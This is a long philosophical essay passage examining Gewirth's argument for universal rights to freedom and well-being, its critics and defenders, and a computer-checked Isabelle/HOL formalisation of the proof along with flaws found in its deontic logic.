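Alasdair MacIntyre objected that claiming to need something differs from claiming a right to it, because only the claim to a right implies that other people ought not to interfere. He also thought that claims to rights make sense only where a society has established rules about who is entitled to what. Such rules exist only in particular times and places, whereas people have acted for purposes everywhere. He compared claiming a right without such rules to presenting a cheque in a society that has no money. If he is correct, Gewirth's description of an agent includes a kind of claim that makes sense only in certain societies.

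Gewirth answered a related objection from Golding, who thought that amoralists could speak of rights only after agreeing on rules for some joint undertaking. Gewirth replied that slaves claimed rights against their masters, and black South Africans against the defenders of apartheid, without any such agreement.

These examples show that a rights claim does not depend on the other side's consent. They are less effective against MacIntyre, because slaveholding societies and South Africa already had rules about entitlement, including the masters' property rights. The slaves could take a concept already in use and demand that it apply to them.

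Gewirth has a better reply. People can be committed to something before they have the means to express it. Someone who accepts that there are seven piles of seven planks is committed to there being forty-nine planks, even if she has never learned to multiply. Likewise, Ruth could be committed to a right even if her society had no practice of claiming rights. But this reply helps only if her need commits her to a right, which MacIntyre denied.

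### The contradiction in denying the right

Gewirth tries to prove the commitment by supposing that Ruth denies it:

1. I must have freedom and well-being.
2. I do not have a right to them. (Supposed for the sake of argument.)
3. It is not the case that all other people ought at least to refrain from interfering with them. (From line 2, because a right and the duty to respect it go together.)
4. Other people may interfere with them. (From line 3.)
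5. I may lack freedom and well-being; that is, it is permissible that I not have them. (From line 4.)

Line 5 contradicts line 1, which Ruth has to accept as an agent. So she has to reject the supposition and accept that she has the right. In *Alan Gewirth*, Brown explicitly states the central assumption, which is that an agent who does not regard interference as impermissible is in effect accepting that it is permissible.

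Golding doubted that the last line contradicts the first, because he took "must" to express a need and "may" to express moral permission. Gewirth replied that both words are normative and rest on the same criterion, which is what Ruth requires to act.

If the criterion is the same, the contradiction is real, because Ruth's purposes cannot require her freedom and also allow her to be without it. But the conclusion then rests on that criterion too. "Owen ought not to lock me in" means only that Ruth's purposes require him not to, and Owen can agree with that and still lock her in.

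If the conclusion is meant to be the stronger claim that Owen has a duty that also has force from his own point of view, the criterion must be one that applies to him, and the contradiction disappears. Ruth can consistently believe both that she must have her freedom and that nothing Owen is bound to respect forbids him to lock her in. She would conclude only that she should protect her freedom herself, for example by keeping a spare key.

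### Wanting non-interference without forbidding interference

Bernard Williams thought that Ruth didn't have to lay down any rule about interference. He accepted that she wants her basic freedom and must oppose actions that would remove it. If she had to choose between a rule that allowed Owen to lock her in and a rule that forbade it, she would have to choose the second. But *Williams’ False Dilemma* reports his objection that she doesn't have to choose either. She can regard the interference as neither permissible nor impermissible and still want it not to happen.

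Beyleveld replies with his Argument from Attitudinal Consistency. He lists the positions Ruth could take on interference against her will and asks what each implies about her attitude to it.

| Ruth's view of unwilled interference | What it implies about her attitude |
|---|---|
| It is required | She ought to want it |
| It is positively permissible, so Owen has a right to interfere | She has a duty not to resist, and ought to want it when it happens |
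| It is impermissible | She ought to oppose it |
| It is neither permissible nor impermissible | She need not want it and need not oppose it |

As an agent, Ruth has to oppose interference against her will. Beyleveld argues that the last view in the table leaves her free not to oppose it, so only the view that interference is impermissible is compatible with her being an agent.

This argument moves too quickly from "this view does not require her to oppose it" to "she is free not to oppose it". The harbour rules may not mention life jackets, but Ruth still has to wear one because she cannot swim. The rules do not conflict with her need, because they do not imply that going without a life jacket is safe. Similarly, her view of what Owen may do can leave open whether she should resist him, while her need for freedom means that she should.

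Beyleveld could correctly reply that Ruth's view of interference, unlike the harbour rules, is her own overall verdict, and that she cannot hold overall both that she must resist Owen and that she need not. But this verdict is about her resistance, so she can be certain that she must resist him without having any view about whether he must refrain from interfering.

Williams also thought that Gewirth's reasoning would prove too much. Ruth wants to reach Norway as much as she wants anything. If wanting her freedom were enough to make her claim a right to it, she should also claim a right to the voyage's success.

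Beyleveld answers this convincingly. Ruth can give up Norway and remain an agent, so she does not have to claim a right to the voyage merely because she acts. Freedom and well-being are different because she needs them whatever she chooses to do. The objection would have been more serious for an earlier version of the theory. According to the Encyclopedia of Ethics, Gewirth once argued that the apparent good of an action justifies it to the agent, who thereby claims a right to perform it. He later moved to rights to the general conditions of action, which he thought could sometimes also oblige others to help the agent.

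### An agent with no opinion about what others ought to do

Golding distinguished two ways of denying a claim. In a strong denial, Ruth asserts that it is not the case that other people ought to refrain. In a weak denial, she merely declines to assert that they ought to. The contradiction in Gewirth's proof arises only if her denial is strong. An amoralist who does not use the word "ought" never says that Owen may interfere, just as someone who rejects astrology never says that Owen's stars permit it.

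Gewirth had raised the same difficulty against himself in *Reason and Morality*. He accepted that it would be conclusive if a prudent amoralist could do without every normative concept, and he tried to show that she cannot. His argument imagines a threat to the agent's life. Suppose that Ruth's house is on fire, and that leaving by the front door is both necessary and sufficient for her to survive. She must then accept a series of judgements:

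1. I ought to leave by the front door.
2. I ought to be free to leave by the front door.
3. All other people ought at least to refrain from stopping me.
4. All other people ought at least to refrain from interfering with my basic well-being.
5. I have a right to basic well-being.

Ruth can hardly refuse the first judgement. If she wants to live and knows that the door is the only way out, she has to recognise that she ought to use it. Gewirth is right that this is an "ought" and that an amoralist needs it, so Ruth cannot dismiss normative language altogether.

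The problem is that "I ought to be free to leave" has two possible meanings. It may mean that Ruth must be free to do what she ought to do, which certainly follows. Or it may mean that other people have a duty to leave her free, which is what Gewirth needs for the third judgement. A burning beam across the doorway would also prevent her from leaving, but nobody would conclude that the beam ought to move. Gewirth can reply that Owen, unlike the beam, understands instructions. That explains why Ruth would shout at Owen and not at the beam, but not why Owen ought not to ignore her. On Gensler's account of "ought", "Ruth ought to leave" entails the command "Ruth, leave" and contains no command to Owen.

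The last judgement turns the "ought" into a right. Gewirth argues that other people *owe* this duty to Ruth because it is grounded in what she needs to be an agent. This step is fairly plausible. If Owen has a duty not to trap Ruth, and the whole reason for it is that she would die, it is natural to say that he owes it to her. The difficulty is in deriving Owen's duty from Ruth's need in the first place.

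Hare's theory gives Ruth another way to speak to Owen. Hare contributed an essay called "Do Agents Have to be Moralists?" to *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, a critical collection that Edward Regis edited in 1984. On Hare's account of moral language, agents do not have to be moralists, because a person can issue commands without judging what people ought to do, and only such judgements are universalizable. Ruth can therefore sincerely tell Owen to get away from the door without committing herself to any view about what neighbours ought to do when a house is on fire.

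Gewirth would answer that this "ought" is prudential, so Ruth can use it without making a moral claim. But she doesn't need it, because by giving the command she has already expressed her opposition and told Owen what to do. She would have to add that he *ought* to obey only if she wanted to claim that he has a reason to. Her interest in getting out gives her a reason to shout, whether or not it gives him a reason to move.

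Beyleveld gives a further argument for the right. If Ruth decided to be impartial, she would have to let Owen's need for freedom and well-being govern her actions in the same way as her own need does. She would have to defend his freedom as well as hers, which amounts to granting him a right to it. Beyleveld argues that giving Owen's need the same importance as her own could have this result only if her own need already amounted to a right.

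But the right could come from impartiality. Before Ruth becomes impartial, her need for freedom gives her a reason to protect her own freedom but gives Owen no reason to protect it. Once she is impartial, his need gives her a reason to protect his freedom too, and that is why he now has a claim on her. She took on this commitment when she decided to be impartial, and she could have built the boat without making that decision.

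## Gewirth's step from one agent's right to everyone's

Suppose, despite the objections to the first half of Gewirth's argument, that Ruth must claim rights to freedom and well-being simply because she acts. She claims them only for herself, and only because she needs them. Gewirth still has to show that she must grant the same rights to Owen, even if she cares nothing about him.

### The rule of generalization

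Gewirth relies on the rule that if having property Q is a sufficient reason for S to have P, then everything that has Q has P. For example, if being over sixty-five is enough to give Ruth a right to a free bus pass, then Owen, who is seventy, has a right to one too. If Owen has no such right because he lives outside the county, then being over sixty-five is not a sufficient reason.

This rule is much harder to reject than Gensler's universalizability axiom, because it depends only on what "sufficient" means. *Williams' False Dilemma* reports that even Bernard Williams, who thought that Ruth did not have to claim a right, called this step "certainly sound". But the rule doesn't determine which property is sufficient. If Ruth could say that she has her rights because she builds good boats, she would only have to grant them to other good boatbuilders.

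### Why being an agent must be enough

Gewirth's argument from the sufficiency of agency is meant to exclude such narrower reasons. In Ruth's voice, it runs as follows:

1. As long as I am an agent, I must accept that I have rights to freedom and well-being. (From the first half of the argument.)
2. I have these rights only because I am a skilled boatbuilder. (Supposed for the sake of argument.)
3. If I lost my skill, I would not have the rights. (From line 2.)
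4. If I lost my skill, I would still be an agent, so I would still have to accept that I had the rights. (From line 1.)

Ruth cannot accept both what line 3 implies and what line 4 requires, so she has to give up line 2. Richard Friedman asked why a prudent agent could not base her claim on merit or desert. Gewirth replied that merit, race and profession all fail in this way, because an agent can lack any of them and still be an agent. The only ground left for her claim is that she is an agent with purposes she wants to fulfil.

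Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, points out that this argument works only if Ruth *has* to claim the rights. A pianist who claims a right to use a practice room because she has paid for it can accept that she would lose the right if she stopped paying, since nothing about being a pianist forced her to claim it.

The rest of the derivation is short:

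5. My being an agent with purposes is a sufficient reason for my having the rights. (From the failure of line 2 and of every other narrower reason.)
6. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being. (From line 5, by the rule of generalization.)
7. I ought to act in accord with the rights of others to freedom and well-being as well as my own. (From line 6, by the link between rights and duties.)

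Line 7 is the Principle of Generic Consistency, or PGC. "All agents" means all prospective purposive agents, Gewirth's term for beings that act, or can be expected to act, voluntarily for their own purposes. Owen therefore keeps his rights while asleep. At line 6, Ruth's claim also becomes moral rather than merely prudential.

The argument does not so easily exclude one narrower property, being Ruth. She can lose her skill, but she cannot stop being Ruth, so a claim based on being Ruth is one she would never have to give up. Being Ruth would be an odd ground for a right to a bus pass. It is a less strange ground for her claim to freedom, because she made that claim on the basis that *her* purposes require freedom, and Ruth is the person who has those purposes.

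### Two ways to generalize the claim

Gewirth argues from each agent's own standpoint, so the claim that all agents have rights can mean two things, which Beyleveld calls distributive and collective universalization.

| | Distributive reading | Collective reading |
|---|---|---|
| From Ruth's standpoint, she must accept | Ruth has the rights | Ruth has the rights, and so does Owen |
| From Owen's standpoint, he must accept | Owen has the rights | Owen has the rights, and so does Ruth |
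| In general | For every agent x, x must accept that x has the rights | For all agents x and y, x must accept that y has the rights |

Gewirth needs the collective reading. On the distributive reading, Ruth can agree that Owen must claim his freedom, and that his claim is as rational as hers, without having any reason to respect his claim. Williams made this objection to an argument he modelled on Gewirth's. He thought one person's reasons for acting are not in themselves reasons for anyone else.

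Chess provides a parallel. Each player ought to protect her own king because she is a player. If Ruth is playing Owen, she must agree that, for the same reason, he ought to protect his king, but she does not have to help him do it.

Huckfeldt (2007) argues in *Categorical and Agent-neutral Reasons in Kantian Justifications of Morality* that Gewirth confused two features of reasons. A reason is categorical if its authority over someone does not depend on what that person wants. It is agent-neutral if it requires everyone to pursue the same particular thing, such as John's freedom from pain, and agent-relative if it requires only one person to pursue it. Huckfeldt accepts that Gewirth has found a categorical reason, since an agent such as Ruth needs her freedom whatever her purposes are, but that reason could still require only Ruth to pursue her freedom.

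He tests this by imagining a world with only two people, in which one of them thinks:

- I ought to pursue my freedom.
- The other person ought to pursue his freedom.
- It is not the case that the other person ought to pursue my freedom.

These statements are consistent. To produce a contradiction, Gewirth would need a further premise, that if anyone ought to pursue their own freedom, then everyone else ought to pursue that person's freedom too. Huckfeldt says this premise is the essence of the morality Gewirth was trying to prove, so Gewirth cannot assume it.

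Gewirth considered an egoist who holds that everyone ought to pursue their own interests. He accused her of using "ought" in two senses. When she says that she ought to guard her freedom, she fully endorses doing so, but when she says that Owen ought to guard his, she may hope that he doesn't. Huckfeldt replies that an agent-relative "ought" is supposed to guide only the agent it is about. A chess player can correctly say that her opponent ought to move his rook while hoping that he won't notice.

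In *Protagonist and subject in Gewirth's argument for human rights*, Chitty finds a similar difficulty in the structure of the proof. He argues that the first half is valid only because the agent who is reasoning is also the agent she is reasoning about. This is no longer true when Ruth reasons about Owen's rights.

### Beyleveld's reply

Beyleveld agrees that Ruth's need for freedom doesn't give her a reason to protect Owen's, but he says Gewirth never argued from the need alone. In his view, Ruth's need determines *what* she must claim rights to. She must claim rights at all because she would otherwise misunderstand what it is to be an agent, and Owen is an agent too. Beyleveld and Bos (2009) answer Chitty in the same way in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth’s Argument*, arguing that these logical considerations take priority over prudential ones.

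On this view, the generalization takes place within Ruth's standpoint. If she must accept that her being an agent is sufficient for her to have the rights, then she must also accept that Owen's being an agent is sufficient for him to have them. This inference is valid, and it gives Gewirth the collective reading.

A critic can object that the sufficient reason was that Ruth is the particular agent who values Ruth's purposes. In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld answers that Ruth cannot think of herself as this particular agent without thinking of herself as a member of a class. If "agent" meant only "the one who values Ruth's purposes", then from her own standpoint she would be the only possible agent, and it would make no sense for her to address a claim to Owen.

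Beyleveld is right about this, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A chess player cannot think of herself as playing White without thinking of herself as a player, and she ought to protect her king because she is a player. That reason applies equally to both players, but gives each a different king to protect.

What Ruth must grant Owen depends on what she meant by claiming a right for herself. If she meant that her purposes require other people not to interfere with her, she must accept that Owen's purposes require the same of others. She can accept that and still lock him in his house. If she meant that others have a duty not to interfere with her, whatever their own purposes are, she must accept that she has the same duty to Owen, and the second half of Gewirth's argument succeeds. Generalizing a claim adds no force to it, though, and Ruth's need for her freedom supported only the first,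 weaker claim. Huckfeldt reaches much the same verdict. He is willing to grant the argument from the sufficiency of agency, but thinks the proof has already failed by the time Ruth claims a right that binds Owen.

*Williams' False Dilemma* offers another route, which Beyleveld calls the Argument for Dialectically Necessary Mutual Recognition. Ruth must accept that, because she is an agent, her will has the final say over whether to protect her freedom. She must also accept that Owen has to think the same about himself. Beyleveld argues that she must trace both requirements to the same authority, agency itself, and so must accept that Owen's will has the final say over his freedom. If she locked him in, she would put her will in place of his.

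The doubtful step is from "Owen must treat his own will as final" to "I must treat Owen's will as final". A general can accept that enemy soldiers must treat their commander's orders as final, for the same reason that her own soldiers must treat hers as final. She can accept this without obeying the enemy commander herself.

Christine Korsgaard also thought that consistency could make an agent acknowledge other people's reasons but not share them. She added that, even if Gewirth's argument worked, it would give the agent duties *about* other people rather than duties owed *to* them. Beyleveld has a good answer to the second objection. Under the PGC, Owen can release Ruth from her duty not to interfere with him, and a duty is normally owed to the person who can release someone from it.

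Korsgaard's own solution was that reasons are public in the same way as the meanings of words. She based this on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle incommunicable to others. If a stranger calls on a man to stop tormenting her, he cannot hear her words as mere noise, so he must recognise that she is someone. Beyleveld replies that this explains at most why he must regard her as an agent. Korsgaard still needs a separate argument for why the claims of agents bind him.

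Beyleveld also has a fallback argument for people who already accept impartiality. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) proclaims that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. Suppose a government minister accepts both this and that she ought to defend her own freedom and well-being. To be impartial, she must also accept that she ought to defend everyone else's. Beyleveld adds that it would be insincere to grant people a right to do something but deny them a right to the means of doing it. He concludes that anyone who accepts the declaration must interpret it in line with the PGC.

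This argument is considerably stronger and applies to a great many people, since governments widely profess to accept human rights. But it doesn't apply to Ruth, an amoralist. Gewirth avoided such arguments because they could not establish a principle that binds every agent.

### Greater rights for greater intelligence

Gensler's theorem allows clever people to use the less clever as they please, provided they sincerely consent to be used by a still cleverer being. Gewirth wants to show that using others this way is inconsistent even for people who do consent. Suppose Ruth is much cleverer than Owen and claims greater rights for that reason.

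According to the argument from the sufficiency of agency, an agent contradicts herself if she says that she has rights to freedom and well-being *only* because she is clever. If an injury dulled her mind but left her able to act, she would have to claim the rights because she was still an agent, and deny that she had them because she was no longer clever.

But she could, without contradiction, grant that every agent has these rights and claim additional ones for the highly intelligent. If she became less intelligent, she would lose only the additional rights, and being an agent never required her to claim those. *Reason and Morality* (1980), a University of Notre Dame dissertation with the same main title as Gewirth's book, likewise argues that Gewirth fails to rule out an unequal distribution of rights.

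Arval Morris called Gewirth's theory elitist. He argued that if people have rights because they are agents, and some are more capable agents than others, it seems that the more capable should have more rights. Gewirth answered that agents claim their rights because they have purposes they want to fulfil, not because of how good they are at fulfilling them. Having such purposes is "an absolute quality, not varying in degree".

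Another critic, Ben-Zeev, objected that Gewirth defines an agent as someone who knows the relevant circumstances of her action, and that both "knowledge" and "relevant circumstances" come in degrees. Gewirth (1982) replied that he meant only the circumstances of the particular action, such as who one is and what one is doing. Ruth may know far more about tides than Owen, but when each of them opens a door, they know equally well that they are doing so.

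This is a good answer to Morris. People's ages vary by degrees, but a ninety-year-old does not get more votes than a twenty-year-old, because both are above the voting age. It doesn't answer someone who introduces intelligence as a second ground for rights. Gewirth could reply that if Ruth's additional rights let her take away Owen's freedom whenever she liked, she would be denying him a right she had just granted. This reply rules out domination, but not every privilege. Suppose Ruth and Owen both need the only dose of a medicine, and she proposes giving it to the cleverer person. Any rule for such a case leaves one of them without something necessary, so she can prefer this rule to tossing a coin without contradicting herself, as long as she accepts that she would lose to somebody cleverer.

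Gewirth did allow rights to vary below the threshold. He thought people who lack some of an agent's abilities have rights in proportion to the abilities they have. Beyleveld accepted this in 1991 but later called it a mistake. With Shaun Pattinson, he developed an argument from precaution instead. Ruth cannot be certain that anybody else is an agent. She would violate the PGC by treating an agent as a non-agent, but not by treating a non-agent as an agent. So she should treat everyone who behaves like an agent as one. She also has some duties to beings that do not behave like agents, if they have interests that would count as necessary goods for an agent.

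### What the principle requires

The PGC requires people not to interfere with one another's freedom and well-being. It also requires them to help those who cannot secure these goods by their own efforts, when they can do so at no comparable cost to themselves. Rights this broad will often conflict, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three criteria that Gewirth uses to settle such conflicts:

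- People may use as much force as they need to stop someone who is violating another person's rights, and courts may punish the offender in proportion to the offence.
- The right to whatever is more needful for action takes priority. Life and health therefore come before the security of one's property.
- Institutions that the principle itself requires may do what individuals may not. A judge who sends a murderer to prison does not violate his right to freedom.

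Suppose that Owen falls off the quay and cannot swim. Ruth can reach him only with the mast she has spent all winter carving, and his weight will crack it. His life is part of his basic well-being, and he cannot save himself. The mast is part of Ruth's nonsubtractive well-being, since losing it will set her back months but leave her able to act. Her loss is not comparable to his, so she ought to hold out the mast.

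If she could save him only by jumping into a current that would probably drown her too, she would be risking a comparable loss and would have no duty to jump. If Owen were safely on land and wanted the mast for a flagpole, he would have no claim to it. Gewirth applies the same ranking to taxation, arguing that the state may tax wealthy people to pay for poor people's basic health care because health is more necessary for action than wealth.

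Ruth can't use the ranking to decide when the goods are equally needful. If Owen and a stranger both fall in and the mast will reach only one of them, she has to choose in some other way.

### Differences from utilitarianism and Kant

A utilitarian would also tell Ruth to break the mast. The two theories disagree about the thousand people who each want one man dead. Hare has to add up their preferences, but Gewirth gives them no weight against the man's life, because nobody needs him to die in order to be an agent. Gewirth objects that utilitarians respect rights only when doing so serves the general good, whereas he bases rights directly on what each person needs in order to act.

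Gewirth still thinks that consequences matter, but only consequences for people's rights, and he calls his view "deontological consequentialism". In the case of Abrams, a lawyer, he denies that this view permits violating one person's right to protect the equally important rights of many others, though it might seem to. Terrorists order Abrams to torture his mother to death and threaten to use nuclear weapons against his city if he refuses. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse and would not be responsible for the deaths that followed, because the terrorists' own choice comes between his refusal and the explosion. He calls this the Principle of the Intervening Action.

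Many people will agree with Gewirth about Abrams, but his principle excuses too much. A shopkeeper might sell a rifle to a man who has just said he will shoot his wife. If the man then kills her, his action comes between the sale and her death, so on Gewirth's principle the shopkeeper is not responsible for her death.

Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* explains that this formula and Gewirth's PGC differ on what people may do to themselves. Kant forbids people to maim or kill themselves, apart from exceptions such as saving a life. Under the PGC, an agent's rights are subject to her own will, so she may give up her safety as long as she doesn't disproportionately damage other people's freedom and well-being against their will. Ruth may therefore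 sail to Norway alone in January, knowing she will probably drown, and she may tell Owen not to rescue her.

This difference comes from the principle about means in the first half of Gewirth's argument. That principle lets Ruth choose to accept damage to her ability to act, and when she generalizes it, everyone has the same choice. Kant rules out that choice by starting from the claim that all rational beings must regard their own existence as an end in itself.

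The two principles also differ about aid. Beyleveld notes that the only perfect duties to others that Kant recognises are negative. A perfect duty leaves a person no latitude about when to fulfil it. Kant thought that people ought to help others, but he left them some freedom to decide whom to help and how much. Under the PGC, Owen has a right to Ruth's help when he is drowning and she can save him but would lose a mast.

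## The computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument

Writing out an argument so strictly that a computer can check every step can reveal its unstated premises. In October 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller, of the Free University of Berlin, did this for Gewirth's argument in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. In April 2019 they added a proof of a stronger conclusion. According to *Safety without alignment* (2023), researchers who hoped to use Gewirth's principle to make AI safe had earlier called for such a check.

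### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. The user supplies the definitions, axioms and steps. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can generalize about properties and propositions as well as individuals. *Computational Logic* (2017) mentions an operating-system kernel and several security protocols that people have verified with Isabelle.

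Isabelle comes with tools that search for proofs, and with a model finder called Nitpick. Given some axioms, Nitpick looks for a small imaginary situation, or model, in which all of them are true. If it finds one, the axioms are consistent. This is worth checking because any conclusion follows from contradictory axioms.

If Isabelle accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, unless the software has a bug. But the axioms may be false, and the symbols may not mean what their names suggest. If someone replaced "Good" with "Blue" throughout the Gewirth proof, Isabelle would still accept it.

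### A logic for "ought" and "I"

Isabelle has no built-in notion of obligation, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to define one. They treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and take their "ought" from a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. Benzmüller and two colleagues had already translated this logic into HOL in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018).

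Carmo and Jones wanted to represent duties that arise when someone violates another duty. For example, Owen ought not to break Ruth's saw, but if he does, he ought to buy her a new one. Their basic formula is O(φ / σ), which means "given σ, it ought to be that φ". The formula can be true only if φ and σ are true together in some possible world. An obligation also carries over to narrower circumstances, as long as fulfilling it is still possible there.

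The Gewirth proof mostly uses a simpler formula, Oᵢφ, which means that φ ought to be true but could be false. The logic also has two kinds of possibility, a wide one (◇ₚ) and a narrower one that covers only what is still open (◇ₐ). Suppose it is July and Ruth's boat has no mast, but she could have reached Norway by August if she had started building it a year earlier. Her arriving by August is possible only in the wide sense.

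Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use the work of David Kaplan, a philosopher of language, to represent "I". The sentence "I am building a boat" is about whoever says it. Kaplan therefore evaluates sentences in a context, which includes a speaker, a place, a time and a world. Some sentences are true in every context although they are not necessary truths. For example, "I am here now" is true whenever anybody says it, but the speaker could have been somewhere else.

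The formalization keeps only the speaker and the world from each context. It adds an operator, □ᴰ, meaning "true in every context", to capture what Gewirth called dialectical necessity. Truth in every context is weaker than truth in every possible world, which Nitpick confirmed by finding a model with one context and two worlds.

### The axioms

The table uses Gensler's symbols ⊃, • and ∼, with ≡ for "if and only if". F(a) means that individual a has freedom and well-being, and Agent(a) means that a acts on some purpose.

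| Axiom in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| If someone acts on a purpose, it is good for them | Acts(a, E) ⊃ Good(a, E) |
| Whatever someone needs for a good purpose is also good for them | (Good(a, E) • Needs(a, M, E)) ⊃ Good(a, M(a)) |
| If something is possible, then it ought to be, given that it is good for someone in every context | ◇ₚφ ⊃ O(φ / □ᴰGood(a, φ)) |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Needs(a, F, E) |
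| Everyone can have freedom and well-being, and can lack them | ◇ₚF(a) and ◇ₚ∼F(a) |
| An agent is an agent in every context | Agent(a) ⊃ □ᴰAgent(a) |
| If something ought to be, it ought to be possible | Oᵢφ ⊃ Oᵢ◇ₐφ |
| Somebody interferes with something if and only if it is not open | (∃b)Interferes(b, φ) ≡ ∼◇ₐφ |

"Good" has the same thin meaning as in Gewirth's own argument.

The formalization defines a right as an obligation that nobody interfere. Ruth has a right to freedom and well-being if it ought to be that no individual interferes with her having them:

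Right(a, F) = Oᵢ∼(∃b)Interferes(b, F(a))

### The proof

Applied to Ruth, the proof runs as follows:

1. Ruth acts for the purpose of sailing to Norway.
2. Sailing to Norway is good for her.
3. She needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.
4. Her freedom and well-being are good for her in every context.
5. Given that they are good for her in every context, it ought to be that she has them.
6. It ought to be that she has them. (From lines 4 and 5, because she can have them and can lack them.)
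7. It ought to be possible for her to have them.
8. It ought to be that nobody interferes with her having them.
9. She has a right to them. (From line 8, by the definition of a right.)

The proof doesn't depend on who Ruth is or what her purpose is, so the conclusion holds for every agent. An ordinary laptop can check the proof in under a second.

The 2018 version proves the distributive reading of Gewirth's conclusion, in which each agent has the right from their own standpoint. The stronger 2019 version proves the collective reading, in which every agent has the right from every agent's standpoint. As an example, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller derive that if Ruth is an agent from her own standpoint, then she is also an agent from Owen's, and from his standpoint nobody ought to interfere with her.

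### What Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that Gewirth's argument needed premises he did not state. The most important is the third axiom in the table, which connects what is good for someone with what ought to be. They describe it as capturing the idea of "seeking the good". They also had to add the axioms about interference and being an agent in every context.

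Another change strengthens Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". Carmo and Jones's logic already rules out impossible obligations, but the proof also needs the claim that whatever ought to be *ought* to be possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller find support for this claim in *Reason and Morality*, where Gewirth writes that someone who ought to do something ought also to be free to do it.

They confirmed Gewirth's claim that the step from "I" to all agents is purely logical, but only if necessity means truth in every context. They had to assume that the interference axiom is true in every possible world as well as in every context. When they assumed only that it is true in every context, their tools could neither prove the conclusion nor refute it.

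Nitpick found a model of the full set of axioms, which shows that they are consistent. The model has one context, one individual and two worlds. It needs two worlds because the individual must have freedom and well-being in one and lack them in the other. Since it contains only one individual, it does not show what happens when two people's purposes conflict.

### Everything possible turns out to be good

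The proof script, *Theory GewirthArgument*, lists the facts each step relies on. No later step relies on line 1 (Ruth acts) or line 2 (her purpose is good). The same proof would therefore show that any individual has the right, even one that never acts. This is a warning sign, because the argument is supposed to start from action.

The proof still needs something to be good for Ruth before it can conclude that her freedom is. It gets this from the goodness axiom that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added, which turns out to be much stronger than it looks:

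1. "Given σ, it ought to be that φ" can be true only if σ and φ are true together in some world.
2. In the goodness axiom, σ is "φ is good for Ruth in every context". Because this covers all contexts at once, it does not vary between worlds. It is true in all of them or in none.
3. The axiom asserts this conditional obligation for every φ that is possible. So σ must be true for every possible φ, which means that everything possible is good for Ruth in every context.
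4. Since σ is true in every world, the obligation carries over to Ruth's actual circumstances. So anything that might or might not be the case ought to be the case.

It is possible for Ruth to lack her freedom. It follows that lacking it is good for her, that she ought to lack it, and that somebody ought to interfere with her. These results do not contradict the theorem, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows obligations to conflict. But nobody can decide what to do using an "ought" that applies equally to Ruth's freedom and to her imprisonment.

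Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the goodness axiom as the weakest implicit premise they could find. They presumably meant it to apply only to things that really are good for an agent in every context. An ordinary conditional is enough to express this: if something is possible, and is good for someone in every context, then it ought to be.

With this change, the proof must use the fact that Ruth acts. Because she acts, she is an agent, and so is an agent in every context. In each context she has some purpose that is good for her, and she needs freedom and well-being for it. So they are good for her in every context, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The revised axioms no longer imply that she ought to lack her freedom.

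### When somebody violates the right

Carmo and Jones's logic has a separate problem, which this change does not fix. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved that violating one obligation makes unrelated things obligatory. Applied to Ruth, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. It ought to be that nobody interferes with Ruth.
2. This still ought to be, given that either nobody interferes with her or the harbour does not flood. (Obligations carry over to narrower circumstances.)
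3. So it ought to be that either nobody interferes with her or the harbour floods. (By a rule for extending obligations to wider circumstances.)
4. This still ought to be, given that somebody does interfere with her. (By carrying over again.)
5. Given that somebody interferes with her, the only way to fulfil this obligation is for the harbour to flood. So, given the interference, it ought to flood.

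If Owen locks Ruth in, then, the harbour ought to flood, and by the same reasoning it also ought not to flood. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026), Kjos-Hanssen used another proof assistant, Lean, to check that the conditions in the Gewirth formalization have consequences of this kind. He also gives the example of a student who can no longer get an A. Given plausible assumptions about which grades are better, the conditions imply that the student ought to get a C, even though a B is still available.

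Kjos-Hanssen's results refute Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's claim that their combined logic is immune to the known paradoxes of obligation, including those about violated duties. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) acknowledge that Kjos-Hanssen found a limitation in Carmo and Jones's logic.

The problem does not invalidate Gewirth's proof, because one could drop the rule used in line 3 and still prove the theorem. Without some such change, though, the logic is a poor guide to what people should do after somebody has violated a right, when they most need guidance.

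### An "ought" that belongs to nobody

Gewirth's argument has two disputed steps. The first goes from Ruth's need to a duty on other people, and the second goes from her right to the same right for everyone. The computer-checked proof contains both steps, but it derives them from its axioms.

In the formalization, "good" is relative to a person, so sailing to Norway can be good for Ruth but not for Owen. "Ought" is not relative to anyone. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre read the "ought" of such logics as "it ought to be the case that". So by the goodness axiom, if something is good for Ruth, then it ought to be the case, and the axiom doesn't specify from whose point of view. A critic who thinks that Ruth's good gives a reason to her but not to Owen will reject this axiom.

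The interference axiom assumes another disputed point, that somebody interferes with Ruth's freedom whenever it is no longer open to her. So if the burning beam in her doorway traps her while everyone else is asleep, somebody is still interfering with her, just as if a hostile neighbour had trapped her. The axiom turns "it ought to be possible for Ruth to be free" into "it ought to be that nobody interferes with her", which is the step Gewirth needed to justify.

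After these steps, extending the right to everyone is easy. The 2019 proof is almost identical to the 2018 one, except that it is about an arbitrary individual instead of whoever is speaking. This substitution works because the "ought" does not belong to the speaker. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are right that the step from "I" to everyone uses only logic, but the goodness axiom had already turned Ruth's "ought" into everyone's.

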